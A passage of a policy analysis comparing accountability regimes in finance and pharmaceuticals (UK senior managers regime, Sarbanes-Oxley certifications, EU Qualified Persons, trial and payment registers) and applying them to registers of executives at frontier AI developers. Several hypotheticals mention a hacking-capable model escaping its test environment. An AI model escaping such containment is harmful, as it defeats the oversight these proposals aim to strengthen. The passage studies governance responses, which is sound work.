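Senior managers' responsibilities could be published in detail. The FCA is not subject to the regime, but it applies the same principles to its own senior staff and publishes their responsibilities, after a parliamentary committee recommended that it produce a map of them. British banks have many more senior managers than the FCA, but a dozen AI developers with perhaps ten each would not.

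### How often regulators punish anyone

In the first seven years of the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), regulators punished one senior manager, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. In 2018 they fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised someone he had hired.

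By 2024 the FCA had opened 68 investigations into senior managers, closed 35 and issued final notices, its formal penalty decisions, to two people, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. It issued 37 final notices of all kinds in the year to March 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement*. *Reference Case Number*, the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, lists the outcomes of investigations into senior managers closed since January 2022. Of these, 28 ended with no formal action, two with a fine or public censure, and none with a ban. Another 23 investigations were still open. The FCA had opened 12 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the part of 2024 that the figures cover.

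An investigation that ends without a penalty isn't necessarily a failure, because the manager may have behaved reasonably. Being under investigation for several years is also unpleasant and can stall a career. But a manager who looked only at the penalties would conclude that they were unlikely to receive one.

No regulator had brought a case under the duty of responsibility by May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. Regulators have used separate conduct rules instead, including one that also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business.

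The case most like a failure at an AI developer involved that rule. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not reach their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready to run the system, and in 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620 for not checking them properly. An AI executive would be in much the same position if they approved a test of a hacking model because a contractor said the test computers were sealed off. The FCA's figures exclude this case because the PRA brought it.

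Penalties have become more frequent since then, but most concern dishonesty or hidden information, which are easier to prove than poor management. In September 2026 the FCA fined Jeffrey Dawkins, the former chief executive of Vector Wealth, £269,333 and banned him from the industry. Dawkins was a paid front for a disqualified company director who secretly controlled the firm, according to HSF Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026). The FCA also fined a former senior manager £20,000 for failing to make sure investors received proper risk warnings. HSF Kramer concludes that managers remain accountable for their responsibilities even if they don't understand their own statements.

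A tribunal upheld a lifetime ban on the hedge fund founder Crispin Odey the same month (Prickett, 2026, *FCA warns firms to tighten non-financial misconduct compliance*). Another case, against Carlos Fuenmayor of BancTrust, is still before the tribunal. The FCA wants to fine him £99,600, a tenth of his relevant income, for not disclosing a foreign investigation and other matters, according to Mondaq's *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*.

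Tribunals have also reduced some fines. In Staley's second case, over misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the tribunal kept the ban but cut the fine from £1.8 million to about £1.1 million. The FCA now wants to change its penalty rules so that it can impose higher fines on individuals (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*).

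### Reforms since 2025

In July 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden. After a consultation that drew 58 responses, it concluded in April 2026 that several legal requirements did not improve conduct or governance. Firms had complained that the yearly certificates for less senior staff had become a formality, and that they had to file a new statement of responsibilities for small changes such as temporary cover. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to report changes.

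The regulators proposed larger changes on 22 October 2026. Firms would no longer certify staff each year, which would affect about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The FCA estimates that complying with the whole regime costs £434.5 million a year and expects this to fall by about 53%, or £230 million, with £133 million of the saving coming from the end of certification. A register of AI executives that listed only those at the top of the company would avoid the cost of certifying staff below them.

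For some roles, such as head of internal audit, firms would only have to notify the regulator instead of getting its approval. Chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs would still need approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that relying on firms' own checks could let in "bad apples".

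According to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), firms would also stop sending updated statements and maps to the FCA, though they would have to keep them, including old statements for at least six years. That saves paperwork, but the regulator would lose its current record of who does what. After a failure, it would have to ask the firm for that record when the firm has most reason to alter it. A dozen AI developers could file every change without much trouble, and a register should probably require them to.

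The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to apply the changes in the second half of that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill. Senior managers would keep their named responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps, which suggests that a government determined to cut costs still thought these requirements were worth having, or at least politically difficult to remove.

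### Who answers for AI at a British bank

The regulators asked in 2022 whether firms should have to make one senior manager responsible for AI. Most respondents opposed this, and the regulators did not create the role. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) explains that the manager of each business area already answers for the AI used there. If a model wrongly turns down loan applicants, the regulator will question the head of lending, even if the technology department chose the model.

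Making senior managers accountable for AI in the areas they run avoids having a single head of AI answer for lending, fraud detection and customer service without running any of them. This approach works less well at a frontier developer, where AI is the whole business and somebody would have to divide it up among managers.

The regime also covers only the financial industry. If the same fault in one developer's model made lending systems fail at three British banks, a senior manager at each bank would have to explain the failure, but nobody at the developer would.

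The Mills Review, a July 2026 report on AI in retail finance for the FCA, found that no respondent wanted to change how the senior managers regime assigns accountability. But when AI systems act on their own while people monitor them, it may be clear which manager is responsible, yet hard for that manager to exercise control or prove that they took reasonable steps. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the review proposes more guidance on what "reasonable steps" means, which a parliamentary committee had already requested.

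Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 10,000 complaints a day and a manager reads 50 of them. The regulators have not said whether that is enough. Managers at frontier developers would face the same uncertainty with more dangerous systems, so a law that holds them responsible should give examples of the checks expected of them.

### What American chief executives sign

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its accounts. The Act also created the regulator for auditors.

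| Section | What it requires | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | With every quarterly and annual report, both certify that they have read it, know of no false or misleading statement in it, and have assessed the company's internal controls | The SEC can sue, seek fines and bar them from running a listed company |
| 906 | Both certify that the report follows the law and fairly presents the company's finances | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for knowingly signing a false certificate; up to $5 million and 20 years if the signing was wilful |
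| 304 | If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, both repay bonuses and profits on share sales from the 12 months after the false report | The SEC can recover the money even if they did nothing wrong |

Anyone can read the signed certificates in the SEC's online database. They cover the company's finances, so a frontier developer's chief executive can truthfully sign one in a quarter when its safety procedures failed badly, unless the failure was serious enough that leaving it out of the quarterly report would mislead investors.

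Prosecutors have trouble proving what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against Scrushy. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge.

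Making executives repay bonuses is a smaller punishment but an easier one to impose. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts chain CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million after others at the company had falsified its accounts. The SEC did not accuse Jenkins of taking part. An AI law could similarly recover a year's bonus from the executive in charge of testing if a model escaped, without having to prove what that executive knew. This would give executives a reason to look for problems, because they could lose their bonuses over problems they did not know about.

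### Did signing make investors trust the accounts?

In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the heads of about 950 of the largest American companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. Most had to do so by 14 August. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant reaction in share prices or trading, whether executives signed or failed to sign.

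One explanation is that investors had already worked out which companies had doubtful accounts, so they learned nothing new from the signatures. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' shares did rise when their chief executives signed. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at a supermarket chain. AI developers are probably more like banks in this respect.

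Neither study can show whether the order made executives more careful. An executive might spend two weeks checking the accounts before signing, and investors might still see only the clean certificate they had expected.

### Did executives take fewer risks?

*Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared changes in American listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with changes in British and Canadian ones, most of which did not have to follow it. For example, if American companies had cut investment from 10% of their assets to 8% while the others had cut theirs from 10% to 9.5%, the extra 1.5 percentage points would count as the effect of the Act.

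American companies reduced their spending on research and equipment relative to companies elsewhere. They also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. All of these are signs of more caution.

It is hard to tell why American companies became more cautious than British and Canadian ones after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act introduced certifications, but around the same time it also brought independent audit committees, costly checks on internal controls and a new regulator for auditors. The American technology boom had also just collapsed, which could have reduced research spending more in the United States than in Britain. Canada introduced its own certificates for chief executives in 2004. If certification alone made executives cautious, Canadian companies should have become more cautious too, so the remaining gap between the United States and Canada may reflect other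 parts of the Act.

Albuquerque and Zhu (2019) tested one of those other parts in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* They compared small companies, which had several extra years before they had to report on their internal controls, with slightly larger companies that had to comply. They found no evidence that the reports reduced investment. This makes the cost of the controls a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that certification was the cause.

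The evidence from Britain is mostly opinion. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved, but the PRA supervises those firms, which gave them a reason to answer favorably. The result also fits poorly with a 2019 FCA review of how banks were applying the regime, which found that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

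The timing of the British regime makes its effects hard to measure statistically. It applied to all banks from the same day in 2016, so there were no similar British banks outside it for comparison, and the vote to leave the European Union came three months later. Most other financial firms joined in December 2019, just before the pandemic.

Australia introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in 2018. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023) interviewed people in the industry for *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* They reported that executives had become more diligent, partly because each knew exactly what they were accountable for. These interviews are more informative than a regulator's survey because the interviewees could describe what they had changed, but the evidence still depends on their own accounts.

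### Being named and being punishable

Most of these rules named people and exposed them to penalties at the same time, so the studies can't separate the effect of naming from the effect of the penalties. Chief executives of large American companies were already well known before 2002, and certification added a signature and the threat of prison, whereas a British head of mortgages was less well known, and the regime added both a public register entry and the threat of a fine.

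*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. It covers bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, who could lose their own property if their bank failed. Under the old law, a husband controlled most of his wife's property, so his creditors could take that too. The states then changed the law to protect the property of women who married afterwards from their husbands' creditors.

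A banker who married a rich woman before the change therefore had more to lose than one who did so a few years later. The public knew both bankers' names, because a bank's president and cashier signed its banknotes, so the two differed only in how much they could lose.

Banks run by men who had married under the new law borrowed more, were more likely to keep bad loans alive and break lending rules, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was largest where the wife was rich, which supports the idea that the cause was how much of their own money the bankers had at risk. These were small banks 150 years ago, and the bankers had no insurance to cover their losses.

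The research on American audit partners tested publicity instead. Those partners could already face lawsuits and inspections, and adding their names to a public database had little measurable effect. Together these studies suggest that exposure to loss has more effect than publicity, although auditing accounts and running a bank are different jobs.

Regulators may still need to name the person responsible for a penalty to work. Before 2016, British regulators could fine individual bankers but often couldn't show which executive had been responsible for a failure. The statement of responsibilities is meant to settle that question in advance, and it can do so even if it is kept confidential. The case for publishing it depends more on whether victims, journalists and future employers would use it, which none of these studies examined.

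### Would such rules also stop useful risks?

The American results can be read as bad news. Companies develop better products through research and new equipment, and shareholders who own many companies usually want each of them to take some risks. A chief executive, whose job and reputation depend on one company, may already be too cautious for them. An AI developer's research spending also includes safety work, so a law that reduced research in general might not reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

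Personal penalties are also one-sided. An executive who releases a medical model that harms patients may be fined, while one who delays a good model for two years faces no penalty, even if patients die whom it might have saved. A cautious executive may also put more effort into writing memos that would look good to an investigator than into testing the model.

Firms told the British government that individual accountability deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans, from taking senior jobs in London. They had an interest in saying so, and they also blamed slow approvals and restrictions on bonuses. Even so, AI developers under a similar rule could lose candidates for head of safety to competitors in countries without one.

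In the New England study, banks whose managers had less to lose took more risks, but the researchers found no evidence that businesses in their counties invested more as a result. This suggests that the extra risk did not add much to growth, at least in that case.

The British test also gives managers some protection, because a bad outcome alone isn't a breach. A manager who took reasonable steps should escape punishment, and most investigated managers do. American law allows bonuses to be recovered without proof of fault, which offers no such protection, so legislators should probably limit this to a fixed share of pay and reserve larger fines and bans for proven failures.

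Lawmakers could also limit the penalties to breaches of a few duties, such as checking that a dangerous model can't escape its test environment. An executive who spent $2 billion on an AI product that nobody wanted would then be accountable only to shareholders.

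## Responsible persons, trial registers and payment records in pharmaceuticals

Since the 1970s, European drug makers have had to employ a named person who can hold back a product. Britain began making banks name their senior managers about four decades later. In 1975 the US Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors can convict an executive over contaminated food or drugs without proving that the executive knew about it. Medicine also has two large public registers, one of clinical trials and one of companies' payments to doctors, and researchers have studied what changed after each began.

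### The person who releases each batch

The EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every licensed maker of medicines to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" available. The Qualified Person is usually a pharmacist or chemist with at least two years' experience in a licensed factory. Before a batch goes on sale, they must certify in a register that the factory made and tested it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. The register is for inspectors, who can ask to see each entry for at least five years.

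Suppose a factory has promised hospitals 200,000 vials of insulin by Friday, and one sample turns out too strong. If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, the company cannot lawfully sell the batch. Directive 2001/83/EC also requires the company to give the Qualified Person the necessary facilities and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. A company that dismissed its Qualified Person to ship on time would therefore have to report the change and could face questions from the regulator.

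Each country decides how to punish a Qualified Person who fails in these duties, but it must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code. It can suspend the person as soon as proceedings begin. A Qualified Person who signs carelessly can lose their career and, in some countries, face prosecution. Because one individual answers for each batch, regulators have "a perfect recourse within a short timeframe" when something goes wrong, according to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*.

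Patients normally cannot look up the name. The EU publishes drug makers' manufacturing licences in a free database but withholds personal details.

The Qualified Person checks each batch against its specification, but the specification can be wrong. In 2018 European regulators recalled many versions of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after finding a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from a Chinese factory. The factory had changed its process in 2012, and Qualified Persons had released batches for years because the required tests did not cover that substance. Someone who approved AI models by checking them against the developer's own framework would likewise miss hazards that the framework did not cover.

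### The person who watches for side effects

Batch tests cannot reveal a side effect that harms one patient in 50,000. Companies that sell medicines in the EU must therefore name another person, the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, to run the system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects. This person must live and work in the EU or a closely associated country, and regulators must be able to reach them at any hour. Britain has a similar rule but also accepts people based in the UK, according to the MHRA's *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*.

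The side-effects officer cannot block a sale. EU rules require the company to give the officer enough authority to influence how it monitors its medicines, but the company remains legally responsible for the monitoring. The officer's name goes into a restricted part of the EU's side-effects database and is "not made public", according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Instead, the public gets each company's contact details for side-effect enquiries, as ECA Academy's *EMA publishes list of contact details for pharmacovigilance enquiries* describes.

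When the officer leaves, the company has ten days to nominate a successor, according to ECA Academy's *How to register a QPPV?*. Under EMA instructions, the new officer, the old one and a more senior manager all sign the letter that registers the change. If the old officer can't sign, the company must explain why. A register of AI executives could copy these rules almost word for word. A regulator learns little from the departing officer's signature, but if it is missing, the regulator knows to telephone that person.

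### Convicting an executive who did not know

American rules give a company's quality control unit the power to reject a batch of medicine, but don't require one named individual to release it. The government can still prosecute whoever was in charge.

The leading case concerned Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, wrote to Acme's president, John Park, about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found rodents there too. They returned in March 1972 and found cleaner conditions but still some contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where he said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

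The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park*. According to the opinion (on Justia), prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave them the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that they failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant knew about it. An executive can argue that they were powerless to prevent it, and once there is some evidence for this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Three justices dissented because they thought the trial judge had let jurors convict Park for holding the job without deciding whether he had been careless.

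At the trial, an Acme vice-president read out the company bylaw that set out the chief executive's duties. Today a prosecutor could use a register entry to show those duties. The 1970 letter probably hurt Park more than the bylaw did, because almost the same people ran sanitation at both warehouses, so he had reason to doubt them. The nearest AI equivalent to the letter is the staff safety reports that California requires large developers to share with their officers every quarter.

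A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, but prosecutors rarely use the doctrine. The government publishes no count, but there have been few well-known cases since 2000. Three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty in 2007 over misleading claims about the opioid OxyContin and paid $34.5 million between them. Four executives of Synthes, a device maker, went to prison for five to nine months after the company promoted a bone cement for unapproved spinal surgery and patients died. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin and Peter DeCoster to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak from their egg farms that made at least 1,900 people ill. The government had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

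With so few cases, it would be hard to measure whether the doctrine makes executives more careful. Its most useful part for AI may be the defence of powerlessness, which would be open to a safety officer who had no veto but not to a chief executive who overruled that officer. Current AI laws contain nothing similar.

### What ClinicalTrials.gov requires

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a free public register of clinical trials, in 2000. By July 2024 it held records of more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, requires registration and reporting for a minority of these studies, mainly later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates.

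Each record names a "responsible party", usually the sponsor (the company, university or hospital that started the trial), though the sponsor can designate the lead researcher instead. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome.

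Failing to report can lead to a public notice of noncompliance, a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and the loss of federal grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. A party that still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice also faces a daily fine. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* puts the current maximum at $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year.

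Many sponsors ignored the law at first, but compliance has since improved. Monique Anderson and colleagues published an early count in 2015, and Nicholas DeVito and colleagues published another in 2020.

| Count | Trials | Results posted on time | Results posted by the date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13,327 that ended in 2008–2012 | 13% | 38% |
| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 4,209 due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
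| FDA, 2026 | Those very likely to be covered | Not given | 70% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | Those it counts as due | Not given | 79% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Nobody has an exact list of the trials the law covers, so each count uses its own method to identify them. The two 2026 figures come from FDA and from TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, which cites a tracker DeVito helped build.

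*Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that Anderson and DeVito each found lower compliance in trials funded by the US government than in those funded by industry. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, written while he headed the FDA's drug centre, suggests that large companies do better because they have departments to handle trial filings. Frontier AI developers are also large companies with lawyers, so a register of a dozen of them would probably have few blanks.

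### Eight notices and no fines

By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold (2026), *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists no fines for any of the eight notices. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). One tracker estimates that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project.

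Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice (FDA, 2024). The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, blames the drafting of the law, which forces officials to go through each trial's files to work out whether it applies. Some sponsors have also left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid reporting, according to research cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*. An AI register that depends on a count of training operations has a similar weakness, because only the developer holds the figures.

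People disagree about why trial results go unreported. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing bad news, and some have. SmithKline Beecham concealed findings that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. Wicks and Clissold, writing on a law firm's blog, blame confusion more than deliberate concealment. Staff leave, nobody knows whose job the filing was, or the sponsor has closed and left no responsible party. Naming an organisation in the register would not have solved these problems, which is an argument for naming a person.

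On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. According to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, European regulators had tried this earlier without the power to enforce reporting, and reporting rates rose substantially, most of all in countries where national regulators also sent reminders. That pattern makes it more likely that the reminders helped. TranspariMED, which proposed the American emails and so is not a neutral judge of them, plans to request the list of recipients and publish the names of those who still have not reported.

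### Did registration change what trials found?

A trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a drug does nothing, and each of ten unrelated outcomes has a 1 in 20 chance of looking better by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can then announce a success. If they registered the main outcome before the trial, anyone can see whether they switched.

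*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

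Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than their main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. This is better evidence that registration mattered than the fall in the success rate from 57% to 8%.

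Like the first studies of named audit partners, this before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from other changes around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials set new drugs against tougher competitors, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out other explanations, such as the institute's greater involvement in running its trials, or improvements in ordinary heart care that left new drugs less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow conclusions about cause.

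Comparing covered and exempt trials from the same years is a stronger method. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* did this with a sample of 243 trials, comparing those that ended before the 2007 law with later trials that the law did and didn't cover. It concluded that the law was working.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA had approved. Before the law, companies either did not publish or misleadingly published 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result. Afterwards, they did so with one of six. Six trials is a very small sample, and this is another before-and-after comparison.

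Someone also has to check registered plans against published results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans their researchers had filed. Only nine reported every outcome as planned, although all five journals had endorsed rules against switching outcomes.

### Payments to doctors

Since August 2013, American law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to record almost everything they give doctors and teaching hospitals, from lunches to research contracts. The government publishes the records every year in a free database, Open Payments. An entry lists the recipient's name, the company, the amount, the date, the purpose and usually the related product. Doctors have 45 days to check and dispute entries before publication. Payments for 2024 totaled about $13 billion, most of it for research.

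Few patients seem to look up payments to their doctors. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 American adults in 2014 and found that 12% knew this information was public and 5% knew whether their own doctor had taken payments. Among the patients they could match to a doctor, 65% had seen one who had taken payments. The database had only just opened, so awareness may have grown since.

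In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica compared Open Payments, the US federal database of drug and device companies' payments to doctors, with journal articles by José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They reported that he had failed to disclose millions of dollars from companies, and he resigned within days. The payments had been public for years, but the omissions came to light only when journalists checked them against his articles.

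The share of doctors who received payments fell from roughly half in 2014 to about 45% in 2018, but that decline has no comparison group. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda used a state that already had its own disclosure law as a comparison and found that national disclosure reduced payments on average. However, payments rose for 14% of doctor-drug pairs. They also fell less for doctors who prescribed heavily, so companies evidently cut back least where the payments were worth most to them.

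The evidence on whether disclosure affects prescribing is mixed. The same three researchers found that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after a 2009 disclosure law than doctors elsewhere, in all three drug classes they studied. But Massachusetts restricted gifts to doctors at the same time. An earlier study by Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect.

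Limits on drug companies' contact with doctors have had clearer results. Ian Larkin and colleagues compared 2,126 doctors at 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits from drug sales staff with more than 24,000 similar doctors elsewhere. Under the restrictions, the promoted drugs' market share fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3%, or about a twelfth. The effect was modest, but it did not depend on patients reading payment records.

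### Where the pressure came from, and whether AI has any

*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes that in 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Between May and October that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714. The editors could not fine anyone, but they could withhold publication. Because researchers submitted their papers to the journals, the editors did not have to search for unregistered trials.

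The Qualified Person has leverage over a manufacturer because a factory can't sell its insulin without that person's signature. The FDA has similar leverage only when a company applies to sell a drug. At other times, it has to find the missing trial, establish that the law covers it and pursue a sponsor that may never need the agency again.

Frontier developers rarely face such a checkpoint, and even New York's filing requirement doesn't let the state turn an unsafe developer away. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create one by requiring approval before release. Private companies could create a weaker one without legislation. A hospital group or a cloud provider could refuse to deal with any developer whose register entry was missing or out of date, much as oil terminals turn away ships without insurance. Losing a large customer would matter more to a developer than New York's fine of $1,000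 a day.

Customers have no say over the company's internal tests, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. Those tests are the best place for something like a Qualified Person. Before each test of a model's hacking skills, a named engineer would certify that the test computers were sealed off from the internet and that monitoring was running. The engineer would not have to judge whether the model was safe, which has no agreed specification and is much harder to check than whether a network connection is closed.

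Developers could also register their safety tests in advance, recording which dangerous abilities they plan to test for and what result would stop a release. The register would keep every dated version, as ClinicalTrials.gov does. The frameworks California requires from developers already contain thresholds, but a developer can change a threshold and explain the change afterwards.

AI laws have no equivalent of Open Payments. The FRONTIER Act would require compliance auditors to explain their conflicts of interest, but developers also pay universities and nonprofits to test models, and some give researchers free computing power. A yearly list of those payments would require no new research. Reporters could compare it with the recipients' public statements about the companies' safety.

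## Does naming them change how much risk companies take?

An entry in a register can't seal off a test computer or delay a release. People who want frontier developers to name their auditors, insurers and executives expect the names to start a chain of events, and their argument has five premises:

1. The entry is true and specific.
2. Someone with power over the company reads it.
3. That reader's response costs the company or the person more than the risk gains them.
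4. The company expects this and changes course before harm occurs.
5. The change lowers the danger and does not merely move it.

Suppose a developer is about to let a group of AI agents practise hacking, and properly sealing off the test computers would take another week. The register names the executive who can stop such tests. It can prevent an accident only if the name is correct and someone with influence knows it. The executive must also worry more about the likely consequences than about losing a week, and must act before the test starts. The team must then not run the same test elsewhere.

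If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real chance may be higher because the premises are not independent, since readers pay more attention to entries they trust. Some uses of a register also need only some of the premises to be true. For example, a victim looking for an insurer after an accident needs little more than an accurate entry.

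In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe a similar chain, which they call an action cycle. They compared eighteen disclosure policies, including company accounts, nutrition labels and drinking water reports. They found that some were clearly effective, others were costly failures, and such policies were more likely to weaken over time than to improve.

### Is the entry true and specific?

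Names are easier to check than claims about safety. For example, an official can call an audit firm and ask whether it did the work.

A register can correctly name who is responsible for a safety commitment even when the commitment itself is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The scores measure only what the documents promise, so a company may be more careful than its framework suggests.

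Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives xAI as an example of a company that complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had kept every promise in such a framework.

The promises can also change without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Developers' accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, and did not mention 30% of the changes even in general terms. For example, Google DeepMind had illustrated one danger level with AI doubling the 2020–2024 pace of research. It later replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates", and its announcement described the levels as "sharpened". Language models did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently,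 so the examples are more reliable than the exact percentages.

A register could reduce the problem by recording which version of the framework the auditor examined, in addition to the auditor's name. Zhu wants developers to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. With such a list, a reader could tell whether two clean audits in a row had tested the same commitments.

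Developers might still prefer to describe executives' duties vaguely. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar incentive in a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. A full summary could help copyright owners sue, while the penalty for omissions is at most $2,500 per violation. A precise description of an executive's duties would likewise help a plaintiff, so the fine for a vague entry has to exceed what a developer gains legally by being vague, and New York's $1,000 a day probably doesn't.

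The trial register ClinicalTrials.gov bears most directly on this premise, because many sponsors ignored its reporting rules while the regulator imposed no fines.

### Does anyone with power over the company read it?

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, made the best-known case against laws that force companies to inform people. They argue that such laws are easy to pass, that companies have little reason to comply helpfully, and that readers can't use the information. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

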